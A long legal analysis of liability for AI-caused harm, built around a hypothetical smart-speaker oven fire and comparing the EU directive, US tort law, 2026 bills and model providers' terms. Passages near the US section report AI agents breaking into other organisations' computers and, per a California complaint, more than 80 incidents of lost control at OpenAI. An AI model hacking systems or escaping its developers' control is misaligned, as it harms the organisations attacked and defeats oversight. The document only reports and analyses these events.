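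If the maker or the provider is based outside the EU, the household can also sue the importer and any authorised representative in the EU. The liability directive defines a representative as someone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer. This seems to include the representatives that non-EU providers of general-purpose models must appoint under the AI Act. If physical goods have neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the firm that stored and dispatched them can be liable.

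The shop is usually not liable in these claims, unlike in claims for a speaker that has stopped working. It is liable only if no EU-based company higher in the supply chain can be identified and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule covers some online marketplaces.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. For example, a letting company might connect 200 smart speakers to an open-weight model on its own server and leave them in the flats it rents out. If the model turns on an oven and this injures a tenant, the tenant can sue the company. The company can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it didn't modify, such as the power supply.

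When several companies are liable for the same damage, the household can demand the full €40,000 from any one of them (including the neighbour's €5,000, if they sue together). That company then has to pursue the others. This protects victims when a small maker has gone bankrupt, but only if the model or another supplier's component was itself defective. If nobody who is liable can pay, countries may compensate victims through a fund but don't have to.

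No contract can limit an injured person's rights under these rules, whether it is the terms a buyer accepts when setting up the speaker or an agreement between the maker and the provider. An injured neighbour who never saw either document would have the same rights as the buyer.

The directive leaves recourse between companies to national law, with one rule for small software firms. If a product's maker agrees not to seek recourse against a software supplier that was a small enterprise when it released its software, the maker is bound by that promise. A start-up that sells a speech filter can therefore ask for such a clause. The directive gives no such protection to a large model provider, so the effect of any terms limiting recourse against it depends on national law.

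### Defences that may matter

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The directive removes most of this defence for connected products, because a manufacturer can't use it when the defect comes from software, an online service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The maker of the voice assistant therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the speaker was safe in January 2028 and that the provider changed something in 2031. The same limit applies to the provider for a model it runs itself.

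The provider's better defence is the speaker's design. A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect is attributable to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. If the maker let the model switch on an oven with no confirmation, temperature limit or timer, the provider has a strong argument that this caused the fire. How far that argument goes is one of the main open questions for AI supply chains. Models almost always cause harm inside products that somebody else designed, so if a missing check always counts as a design fault, providers will seldom pay victims anything. A court is more likely to ask whether the model failed in a way that a competent maker could have foreseen.

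It is less clear whether the instructions the maker sends to the model with each request also count as "instructions" here. The wording refers to instructions given to the component's manufacturer, such as specifications for a custom part. A line telling the model to "be helpful and act without asking" goes to a computer the provider runs, not to the provider itself, so the provider would have a stronger argument if it treated the line as part of the product's design.

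A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. It applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so if researchers could first have found a flaw in 2030, during that period, the defence fails for a fire in 2031. The defence might work for an entirely new kind of attack, but it has little value for misread commands, which anybody can discover with enough testing. In Finland manufacturers can't use it at all, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

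A company has a defence if complying with the law is precisely what made its product defective. A provider that has to shut down a model overnight on a government's orders, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, might try this defence if heating systems that rely on the model fail and pipes burst. The defence fits this case badly, because an order to stop supplying a model doesn't require a smart speaker to let a house freeze, and the speaker's maker could have built in a minimum temperature.

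A household's own fault can reduce or eliminate its compensation. Ignoring a safety update the maker sent out would count as fault. This will come up mainly with speakers that store their own model, because updates to an online model reach every home automatically.

### Free and open models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. If the maker of the voice assistant had used a model that a university group published for free, the household could sue the maker, but not the group, for the model's defects. The maker would have nobody from whom to recover the compensation it paid.

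Companies that give away models may not qualify for the exemption. Software isn't exempt if its developer charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than the software's security and compatibility. The directive doesn't make clear whether releasing a free model to attract customers to a paid cloud service counts as commercial. Januschewsky considers a smaller version of this question, about free tools on a business website, and tentatively concludes that the business context outweighs the lack of a price. The licence may also rule out the exemption, because the recitals describe free software as something anyone may run, study, change and share, and some open-weight licences forbid certain uses or users.

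Even a commercial publisher of open weights is in a better position than a provider that runs its own model. The publisher never sees the speaker's requests and can't switch off a copy, and the speaker's maker may have fine-tuned or compressed the model before using it. The publisher can point to any such changes. But it will often fail if it argues that the defect arose after release. A downloaded model does not change by itself, so the tendency to misread "off" was probably there when the maker downloaded it.

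### Time limits

The injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or ought to know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. If the household learns in September 2031 that the speaker caused the fire, it has until September 2034 to sue the maker. If it has no reason to suspect the provider until the maker discloses its logs in 2033, the three years for suing the provider start then.

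The right to compensation also expires ten years after the company placed the product on the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly, such as lung disease from smoke. For a speaker supplied in January 2028, it expires in January 2038, three years after the maker's security support ends. A person who has already gone to court by then keeps the right.

The directive leaves liability during those three years uncertain. It does not require anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that can supply them still has the product within its control, so it can't rely on the later-defect defence when a missing safety update causes harm. If criminals start a fire through an unpatched speaker in 2036, the household will argue that the maker could have fixed it, and the maker will reply that it had told buyers when support would end. The text seems to favour the household. A maker might respond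 by dismantling its update system on the last day of support, which would protect it in court but leave the speakers less safe.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year liability period, even when the maker carries it out through a software update, but ordinary updates don't. If the maker replaces the model in March 2031 without having planned for it in the first risk assessment, its liability for the old speakers might therefore extend to March 2041.

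### Three oven fires

The same fire can have different causes. In each version the household and its neighbour lose the €40,000 in the table above.

| What happened | Liable to the household | Who probably bears the final cost |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changed its service | Maker, and probably the provider | Mostly the provider |
| The maker ignored a warning | Maker, and perhaps the provider | Almost entirely the maker |
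| The maker replaced a retired model badly | Maker | Maker |

Suppose that when someone says "heat the oven for half an hour", the model returns one command to switch the oven on and another to switch it off 30 minutes later. In February 2031 the provider leaves the model snapshot unchanged but adds a safety filter around it, which sometimes deletes the second command. The family goes to bed and the oven stays on. The household needs to prove only that the speaker failed to switch the oven off, not why. The maker can't blame the filter, because the maker consented to the provider's service. The provider's service was probably defective too, since it silently removed part of an answer.

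If the maker pays the €40,000, national law determines how much it can recover from the provider. Under German law, this has long depended mainly on how far each company caused the damage. A court might assign one quarter to the maker, because a simple timer in the speaker would have switched the oven off, and three quarters to the provider. The provider would then owe the maker €30,000, unless their contract limits the amount.

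In another version, the provider discovers in October 2030 that the snapshot sometimes ignores the word "don't". It emails its customers to describe the fault and recommend asking users to confirm any command that could cause harm. The maker's copy goes to an engineer who has left the company. In March someone says "don't turn the oven on yet", and the oven heats a plastic chopping board left inside. The maker is liable with or without the email, because liability under the directive does not depend on fault. But the email could help the household prove carelessness, and it may then be able to claim under national law for losses the directive excludes, such as the €1,500 camera.

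The household could also try to sue the provider, since a warning does not make a defective component safe. The provider would have a good chance of defending itself by pointing to the speaker's missing confirmation step. If the two companies disputed how to split the compensation, the provider would probably pay little or nothing, because it told the maker about the fault and how to contain it. It might pay a small share if it could easily have corrected the snapshot itself during those five months.

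In the last version, the provider retires the snapshot on 1 March 2031 after 60 days' notice. The maker tests the recommended successor on music and heating but not on the oven. Unlike the old model, the successor switches the oven on before setting a temperature, and the maker's code treats a missing temperature as the maximum. A tray of oil catches fire. The fault lies in the maker's code, because the provider never promised that the model would set the temperature first. The short notice is no defence, because the maker could have disabled oven control on 1 March until it had finished testing. Disabling it might have led to refunds under sales law, but at €50 a household, the maker would have had to refund 800 households before the refunds cost as much as the fire.

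If the provider, rather than the maker, had switched the speaker's requests to the successor, as Google has done, the maker would still owe the household the full amount. But it could ask the provider for a share, arguing that it had never agreed to run its oven on a model it hadn't tested. Its chances would depend on the provider terms it had accepted.

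## Who pays for harm under US law

If the same oven fire happened in the United States, the family's claim would depend mainly on its state's tort law, which judges have developed case by case, because the US has no equivalent of the EU's directive. Lawyers often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't binding, but courts in many states follow parts of it. The family could claim under product liability law, where it must show that something was defective, or in negligence, where it must show that a company was careless.

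American product liability law is less strict than the EU's for the kinds of faults AI models tend to have. According to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), courts are strict about manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that makes one bottle explode. For design defects, most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and for missing warnings they ask whether the company acted reasonably. A model that reverses one oven command in 10,000 does so in every home, so the flaw is almost certainly in its design. The family would argue that a confirmation step would have cost the maker very little and prevented the fire.

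### Whether a model is a product

The speaker is clearly a product, so whether something counts as a product matters mostly for claims against the model provider or a company that sells only an app. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Services are not products. Sharkey traces this distinction to judges' reluctance to hold doctors, accountants and other professionals strictly liable for their advice. Sharkey proposes dropping the tangibility test and treating AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale, but this is not current law.

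Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable for errors that had made two readers so ill that they needed liver transplants. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like the charts. A model that switches on an oven resembles a chart more than a book, while one that recommends too low a temperature for chicken is closer to the mushroom guide.

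Courts have recently looked at each alleged defect separately. In November 2023, a federal judge in California hearing claims that social media harms children refused to decide whether the platforms as a whole were products. The judge instead examined features such as parental controls one by one. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads the leading chatbot case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, as applying the same approach to generative AI.

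Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent a lot of time talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. It treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling settled. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents it as a change in the law, and *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) also describes the court as finding that the app was a product. A 2026 article on Mondaq says the question remained open. The more cautious reading seems right, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's version of the facts is true, and one trial court's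 decision doesn't bind others. The case is unlikely to produce a firmer ruling. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, leaving 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

Other courts will have to decide the point. In California, plaintiffs in a group of consolidated suits accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market with a flattering design and too few safety features, the National Law Review reports. In a separate case in San Jose, Google argued on 15 May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable targets for product liability claims, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause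 a suit over a murder-suicide that the family blames on ChatGPT. But the ruling was about whether the federal court should wait for a similar state case, according to *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (The Answer San Diego), so it gives little guidance on who is liable. In all these suits, the company that made the model also sold the chatbot.

### When the supplier of a part must pay

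Section 5 of the Restatement gives an injured person two ways to hold a component supplier liable. One is to show that a defect in the component itself caused the harm. The other is to show that the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that the defect caused the harm. A supplier is not liable if its component was sound and it took no part in the design, even if the finished product is dangerous.

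The rule makes sense for a company that sells sand, rubber or small motors, which may have thousands of customers and can't become an expert in everything they build. The buyer knows what the product is for and can test the part. Model providers can make much the same argument, since they often don't know what their customers have connected to a model.

A model differs from a motor in other ways. An engineer can check a motor against its specification to tell whether it is faulty, but there is no agreed limit on how often a general-purpose model may confuse "on" with "off" before the model itself counts as defective. The provider of an online model also keeps control of it after delivery, unlike the seller of a motor. The speaker's maker cannot take the model apart as it could a motor, and can only send it test commands and look at the answers.

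These differences are reasons to expect more of a model provider than of a gravel merchant, at least when only the provider can see or fix the fault. Sharkey relies on a California Supreme Court opinion that describes component makers as part of the enterprise that produces and markets a product, and sometimes as the party best placed to make it safe. Sharkey concludes that the developer of a foundation model may be liable for a defective component even if it disclaims responsibility for what others build. This argument is persuasive for a snapshot that reverses simple commands, but much weaker where the model works about as well as documented and the speaker's maker left out a check.

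Showing that a provider took part in the design is harder. According to the Restatement's comments, technical advice about a component is not enough alone. A maker that signs up online and reads the provider's public guide to controlling devices gets only advice. If the provider's engineers spent two months with the maker deciding which oven commands the model could send without confirmation, the provider probably took a substantial part in the design and could be liable even if nothing was wrong with the model.

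A supplier can also have defences based on its customer's actions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that a software vendor is less likely to be liable if the customer substantially modified the software, or if the defect came from the customer's own specifications. A supplier would probably raise both defences against a maker that had fine-tuned the model on its own household commands.

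### What courts have ruled about suppliers

Garcia is the closest any American court has come to applying the component rule to a foundation model. The court let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of Character.AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind this theory, which were that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology and intellectual property, and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. AI Laws, another legal blog, treats the last allegation as the one that satisfies the Restatement's test.

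Few providers have as close a history with a customer as Google has with Character.AI. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers for the families say Character.AI's founders developed the technology at Google while working on its LaMDA model, and left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot. Google rehired both founders in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The speaker's maker has only an account with its provider and a monthly bill. Garcia would help the family with the burnt kitchen only if the provider had been much more involved than that.

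Mobley v. Workday tests a different basis for supplier liability, that the supplier acted as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleged that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, had repeatedly rejected him because of his race, age and disability. On 12 July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that the employers had given Workday the job of rejecting candidates, which their staff used to do. A spreadsheet that sorts names as the employer instructs would not take over that job. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 the same court allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants nationwide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case among those that show who is responsible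 for an automated system.

This theory works because federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents. No such law covers ovens, so the family could not simply use the same theory. The theory matters more to a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model. A claimant might try to hold the model provider liable, but the provider could respond that it only supplied a tool and that the software company decided how to rank people.

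The Ninth Circuit addressed AI agents in a 2026 decision on federal hacking law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes the decision as saying that an AI agent can't violate that law, but the person behind it might. The same logic should apply to the voice assistant. The speaker can't be a defendant, so the dispute is over which company is responsible for it, and the decision gives a product maker and its model provider little guidance on that question. No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether a provider must pay for harm caused by an unrelated company's product.

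On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the company's own conduct as a developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this led to the July attack on Hugging Face, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim about harm to rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards.

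The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants would bring the penalties to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have often counted violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. None of this money would go as damages to companies that built on OpenAI's models. If the case reaches trial, though, evidence about what OpenAI knew could help later plaintiffs who need to prove carelessness.

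### Warnings and recalls after the sale

A company's duties can continue after it has sold a product. Section 10 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn if a reasonable seller would have done so. It looks at four things:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- whether it can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of the danger
- whether a warning would reach them in a form they could act on
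- whether the risk justifies the cost of warning them

Not every state has adopted this duty to warn. Where it exists, the voice assistant's maker could hardly avoid it, because the maker can message every household through its app within minutes. The provider doesn't know the households, but it has the email address of every maker with an account. A court would probably expect the provider to warn the makers and might let it rely on them to pass the warning on.

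Sharkey goes further, using the US Supreme Court's 2019 decision in Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries. Companies had sold turbines and other ship equipment without asbestos, other firms' asbestos parts were added later, and sailors fell ill. The court held that the equipment makers could have had a duty to warn. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator may likewise have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning it to make abusive images of children. This stretches the case, because DeVries applied maritime law and its rule covers equipment that requires the dangerous part, while an image generator doesn't require abusive training data. The decision bears more directly on smart speakers, which require a model, so their makers may have to warn about dangers in models they didn't build.

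The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order issued under a statute or regulation requires a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily, and the seller then fails to act reasonably in recalling the product. Separate federal rules require companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly about products that could create a substantial hazard, and the Commission can seek a recall.

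A rule about recalls probably does not suit an online model. Recalling toasters is expensive because they are in people's homes, whereas the provider still has the model and supplies it again with every answer. A provider that keeps serving a snapshot it knows reverses oven commands looks more like a company still selling a faulty toaster than one that failed to recall it. No court has had to decide this. If a court accepted this comparison, a provider that learned of a serious fault would need a good reason to keep the snapshot running.

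### Negligence as the main claim

A plaintiff can sue for negligence whether or not the model counts as a product. They have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused the damage. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models.

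Product liability fits badly when a developer gives away a model's weights, lets a few partners use it privately or runs it only inside the company, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover all of these cases and takes better account of benefits that a developer creates for society but doesn't get paid for. A court asking whether a precaution was reasonable can count the useful products that the precaution would have blocked. Vicarious liability would instead make the developer answer for its model as an employer answers for an employee, but then courts would need a standard of careful behaviour for machines.

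Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. First, courts would let a case go to the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people legitimately expect. Product liability already has a similar rule for malfunctions. An oven that comes on when someone says "off" would seem to qualify, so anyone it injured would not have to pay an expert to find the mistake in the model's training. Second, courts would extend the developer's duty to economic and emotional injuries when the model's conduct closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which might cover an agent that drains a customer's bank account.

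Most legal writing on AI liability rejects negligence, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. One objection is that negligence is hard to prove. The family has to say what a careful developer would have done, but the developer holds the test results and there is no settled industry standard to measure it against. The malfunction rule would remove much of this difficulty, but it is only a proposal. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm also thought state tort law was flexible enough to deal with AI in the meantime.

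Ramakrishnan also argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find can be used against them. A provider that has tested its snapshot on household commands and recorded the failures is easier to sue than one that never tested it, even though negligence also covers risks a provider should have known about. Ramakrishnan therefore considers lawsuits inadequate on their own and calls for regulation before release.

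A supplier can owe a duty to its customer's customers if it is closely enough involved. After a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal judge found that Accenture, which ran some of Marriott's IT systems, had its own duty of care to Marriott's guests. IAPP notes that Accenture's long, close involvement with the compromised systems was a major factor in that decision. A model provider on standard terms knows far less about the speaker than Accenture knew about Marriott's systems, but it operates part of the speaker every day.

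### When a withdrawn model costs only money

The cases so far involve injuries or damaged property. When a provider withdraws a model, the product maker usually loses only money. Under the economic loss rule, a company that has suffered purely financial harm from a product or contract generally can't sue in tort and has to rely on the contract.

The leading case is East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1986. Turbines in several oil tankers had failed, and the companies that chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The court rejected the claims because the turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that businesses can bargain over such losses through warranties and prices, whereas accidents that hurt people are unexpected. This was again a maritime case, but most states follow a version of the rule.

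Suppose the provider withdraws the speaker's model overnight and the service is down for 18 days, as Claude Fable 5 was. The maker gives 4,000 American households a $50 credit each and loses $300,000 in sales, for a total of $500,000. All of this is economic loss, so the maker can recover only what its contract with the provider allows, which is usually little. A household that can no longer use the oven control has lost part of the speaker's value. This is also economic loss, so the household needs a warranty claim or a consumer protection law to recover it.

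The result changes if other property is damaged. If the heating shuts down with the model and pipes burst in 30 homes, those families can sue in tort. A maker that pays them may be able to claim a share from the provider if the provider was also at fault. But as in the EU, the maker would first have to explain why its speaker didn't keep the heating on without the model.

The economic loss rule has exceptions, which vary by state. A maker may be able to sue for fraud if the provider's sales staff promised to keep a model until 2032 after the company had decided to retire it in 2030. In 2013 Florida's Supreme Court confined the rule to product liability cases. A provider there that argues its model is a service might avoid strict liability but also lose the rule's protection, though the maker would still have to show a breach of some duty beyond the contract. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would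 not help the maker much, because it concerns how a model behaves, and retiring a model is a decision by the company's managers.

### How the bills would divide the blame

Legislators have proposed several ways to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm. None of the listed federal bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

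| Law or proposal | Who would answer for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | The system's developer; a deployer that substantially modifies it | Introduced September 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The model's developer, together with other companies that helped cause the harm | Published July 2026 for states to adopt |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever existing law holds liable, without the excuse that the AI acted by itself | In force since January 2026 |
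| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate) | Reckless operators and careless developers, for hacking only | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers, under a duty of care | In negotiation in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (House) | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily | Draft, October 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide, so courts could no longer reject a claim on the grounds that software isn't a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary says that private individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue developers over defective design, missing warnings and broken warranties. The bill would override state law only where they conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product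 Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

According to the bill's findings, in the text on Congress.wiki, unpredictable liability hurts small businesses in particular. Yet the bill is written for a developer and a deployer, and the voice assistant has a longer supply chain. The model provider developed the model and the speaker's maker developed the finished system, so each could argue that the other is the "developer" of whatever went wrong.

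The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* defines a frontier model as a product, even when customers only reach it online, and names its developer as the manufacturer. The developer avoids liability only if it proves that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and instructions don't count as such a change, so the product maker's work on household commands would not relieve the developer of liability.

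Under the model bill, every company whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be liable for all of it, and could then recover shares from the others based on what each contributed and knew. Contract terms that make a product maker cover the developer's liability would be void. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions from missing records. Providers now typically keep requests for 30 days or less.

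The bill gives product makers limited help because these rules apply only if the model itself is defective. If a court finds that the model was sound but the speaker lacked a sensible check, the maker bears the liability alone, as it does now. The bill also defines "deployer" very widely, to include anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. A person who carelessly tells the speaker to heat the oven and leaves the house could therefore be jointly liable to the neighbour. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and a legislature could easily narrow the wording.

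States have passed more AI laws than Congress. In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures, by Leake & Andersson's count, though most have nothing to do with compensation. One exception is California's AB 316, which bars any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. Companies can still use other defences, including that somebody else was at fault, so the maker and the provider could still blame each other. Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that break the law's safety rules. The company that offers the chatbot is liable, whoever made the model. The law excludes ordinary voice-controlled speakers that don't build a relationship with the user, so the voice assistant would normally be exempt, unlike a talking toy such as FoloToy's bear.

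The autumn 2026 proposals in Congress were mainly a response to AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report). Giving the two roles separate duties is clearer than most of the alternatives, but the bill covers hacking, so it would not apply to harm from a misheard oven command.

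Other senators were discussing a broader duty of care. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) describes a plan under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The effect on injured people would depend largely on whether "state AI laws" included a law like AB 316, or even ordinary tort claims.

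On 7 October Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. The neighbour with the smoke-damaged flat might benefit. The White House had chosen another approach a week earlier, when AI executives signed a statement that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but a moral commitment does not give a family with a burnt kitchen grounds to sue.

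### The oven fire in an American kitchen

If the fire does $40,000 of damage in March 2031 and federal law hasn't changed by then, the family would sue the speaker's maker for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. It could usually sue the shop too, because American product liability traditionally covers retailers. But many states protect a shop that had no part in the defect, as long as the manufacturer can pay.

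The claim against the model provider would depend on what went wrong. If the provider's new safety filter had deleted the command to switch the oven off, the family could argue that the component itself was defective. If the provider had known about a fault for months and told nobody, the family could add a claim for failure to warn. If the maker had moved to a new model without testing it on ovens, the provider would probably be dismissed from the case early, unless its engineers had helped with the move.

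American procedure would help the family find out which of these happened. Once the case is under way, the family can demand documents from the defendants and also from companies it hasn't sued, whereas the EU directive provides for disclosure only by defendants. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because each side normally pays its own lawyers and an expert who can explain a language model to a jury might charge more than the kitchen is worth. A home insurer that has paid for many such fires could more easily afford these costs.

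How much the family collects may depend on the state. Suppose a jury finds the maker 75% responsible and the provider 25%, and the maker has gone bankrupt. In a state that makes each defendant liable for the whole loss, the provider owes the family $40,000. Many states have limited or abolished that rule. If each company pays only its own share, the provider owes $10,000 and the family bears the other $30,000 unless the shop or an insurer covers it.

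## How contracts and insurance move the cost

The contract between the speaker's maker and the model provider largely determines how much the company that pays for the burnt kitchen can recover from the other. A small maker usually accepts the provider's standard terms online without negotiating.

### What the standard terms promise

The table compares the terms of two model providers with those of Google Cloud, which hosts models from Google and other companies. An indemnity is a promise to pay another company's legal costs and damages if an outsider sues that company.

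| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service matches its documentation | None |
| Cap on most claims | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Same | Same |
| Ending or changing the service | 30 days' notice to end the contract, for any reason | Email if an update materially reduces what the service does; the customer may leave | 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or material function |
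| Provider indemnifies the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies the provider for | Its inputs; use that breaks the rules | Its own applications and content; use that breaks the agreement | Its data and applications; use that breaks the rules |

The first column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and the second from the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement. A version of OpenAI's agreement dated 1 January 2026 keeps the customer's right to leave and the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Most of the third column follows ConductAtlas's summary of Google Cloud's October 2026 terms.

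Anthropic provides its service "as is" and does not promise accurate answers, so a snapshot that confuses "on" with "off" does not breach the contract. OpenAI's warranty covers slightly more because it refers to the company's documentation, which includes whatever OpenAI publishes for customers. Its published policy promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. A maker that got only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's retirement could argue that OpenAI broke its warranty. OpenAI would probably answer that a retirement schedule doesn't describe how the service works.

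Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it can end the whole contract on 30 days' notice. It may also suspend access if continuing would materially raise its costs or if a supplier cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI can end the contract early only in a few cases, such as a breach, an insolvency or a likely intellectual property claim that it can't practicably resolve in another way, but it can change the service. A customer that objects to a material reduction in the service has five business days to decide to leave, and on a literal reading it may still owe the rest of any minimum spending it agreed to. OpenAI also excludes liability for failures caused by government action, so a product maker would have no claim against it over an order like the one against Claude Fable 5.

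Google Cloud's promise of 12 months' notice is less useful than it looks for a product that should last seven years, because it doesn't apply when Google replaces what it removes with something materially similar. Google would say a newer Gemini model qualifies. Google's separate service for developers, which rerouted requests from Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, has its own terms.

Some terms may forbid the voice assistant altogether. Google Cloud bars "high risk activities", meaning those in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage to property. Its examples include nuclear plants and air traffic control, but switching on an oven in an empty house also fits the definition. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Google gained the right in September 2026 to terminate immediately if it reasonably decides that a customer's material breach can't be cured, and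 in October it extended the high-risk bar to AI agents. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid developers to use the API in any service that people under 18 are likely to access, and Google kept that rule in the 2025 version. A speaker in a family kitchen would seem to break it.

### Indemnities cover copyright, not fires

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud will all defend a customer against claims that their service infringes someone's copyright, but this cover can be limited for a company that builds products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude answers that a customer uses in combination with products OpenAI didn't supply, which applies to nearly everything a smart speaker says. They also exclude voices made with OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice feature. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the combination gave rise to the claim.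 Google Cloud limits its extra AI indemnities to a list of services, which includes generally available versions of Gemini but not previews.

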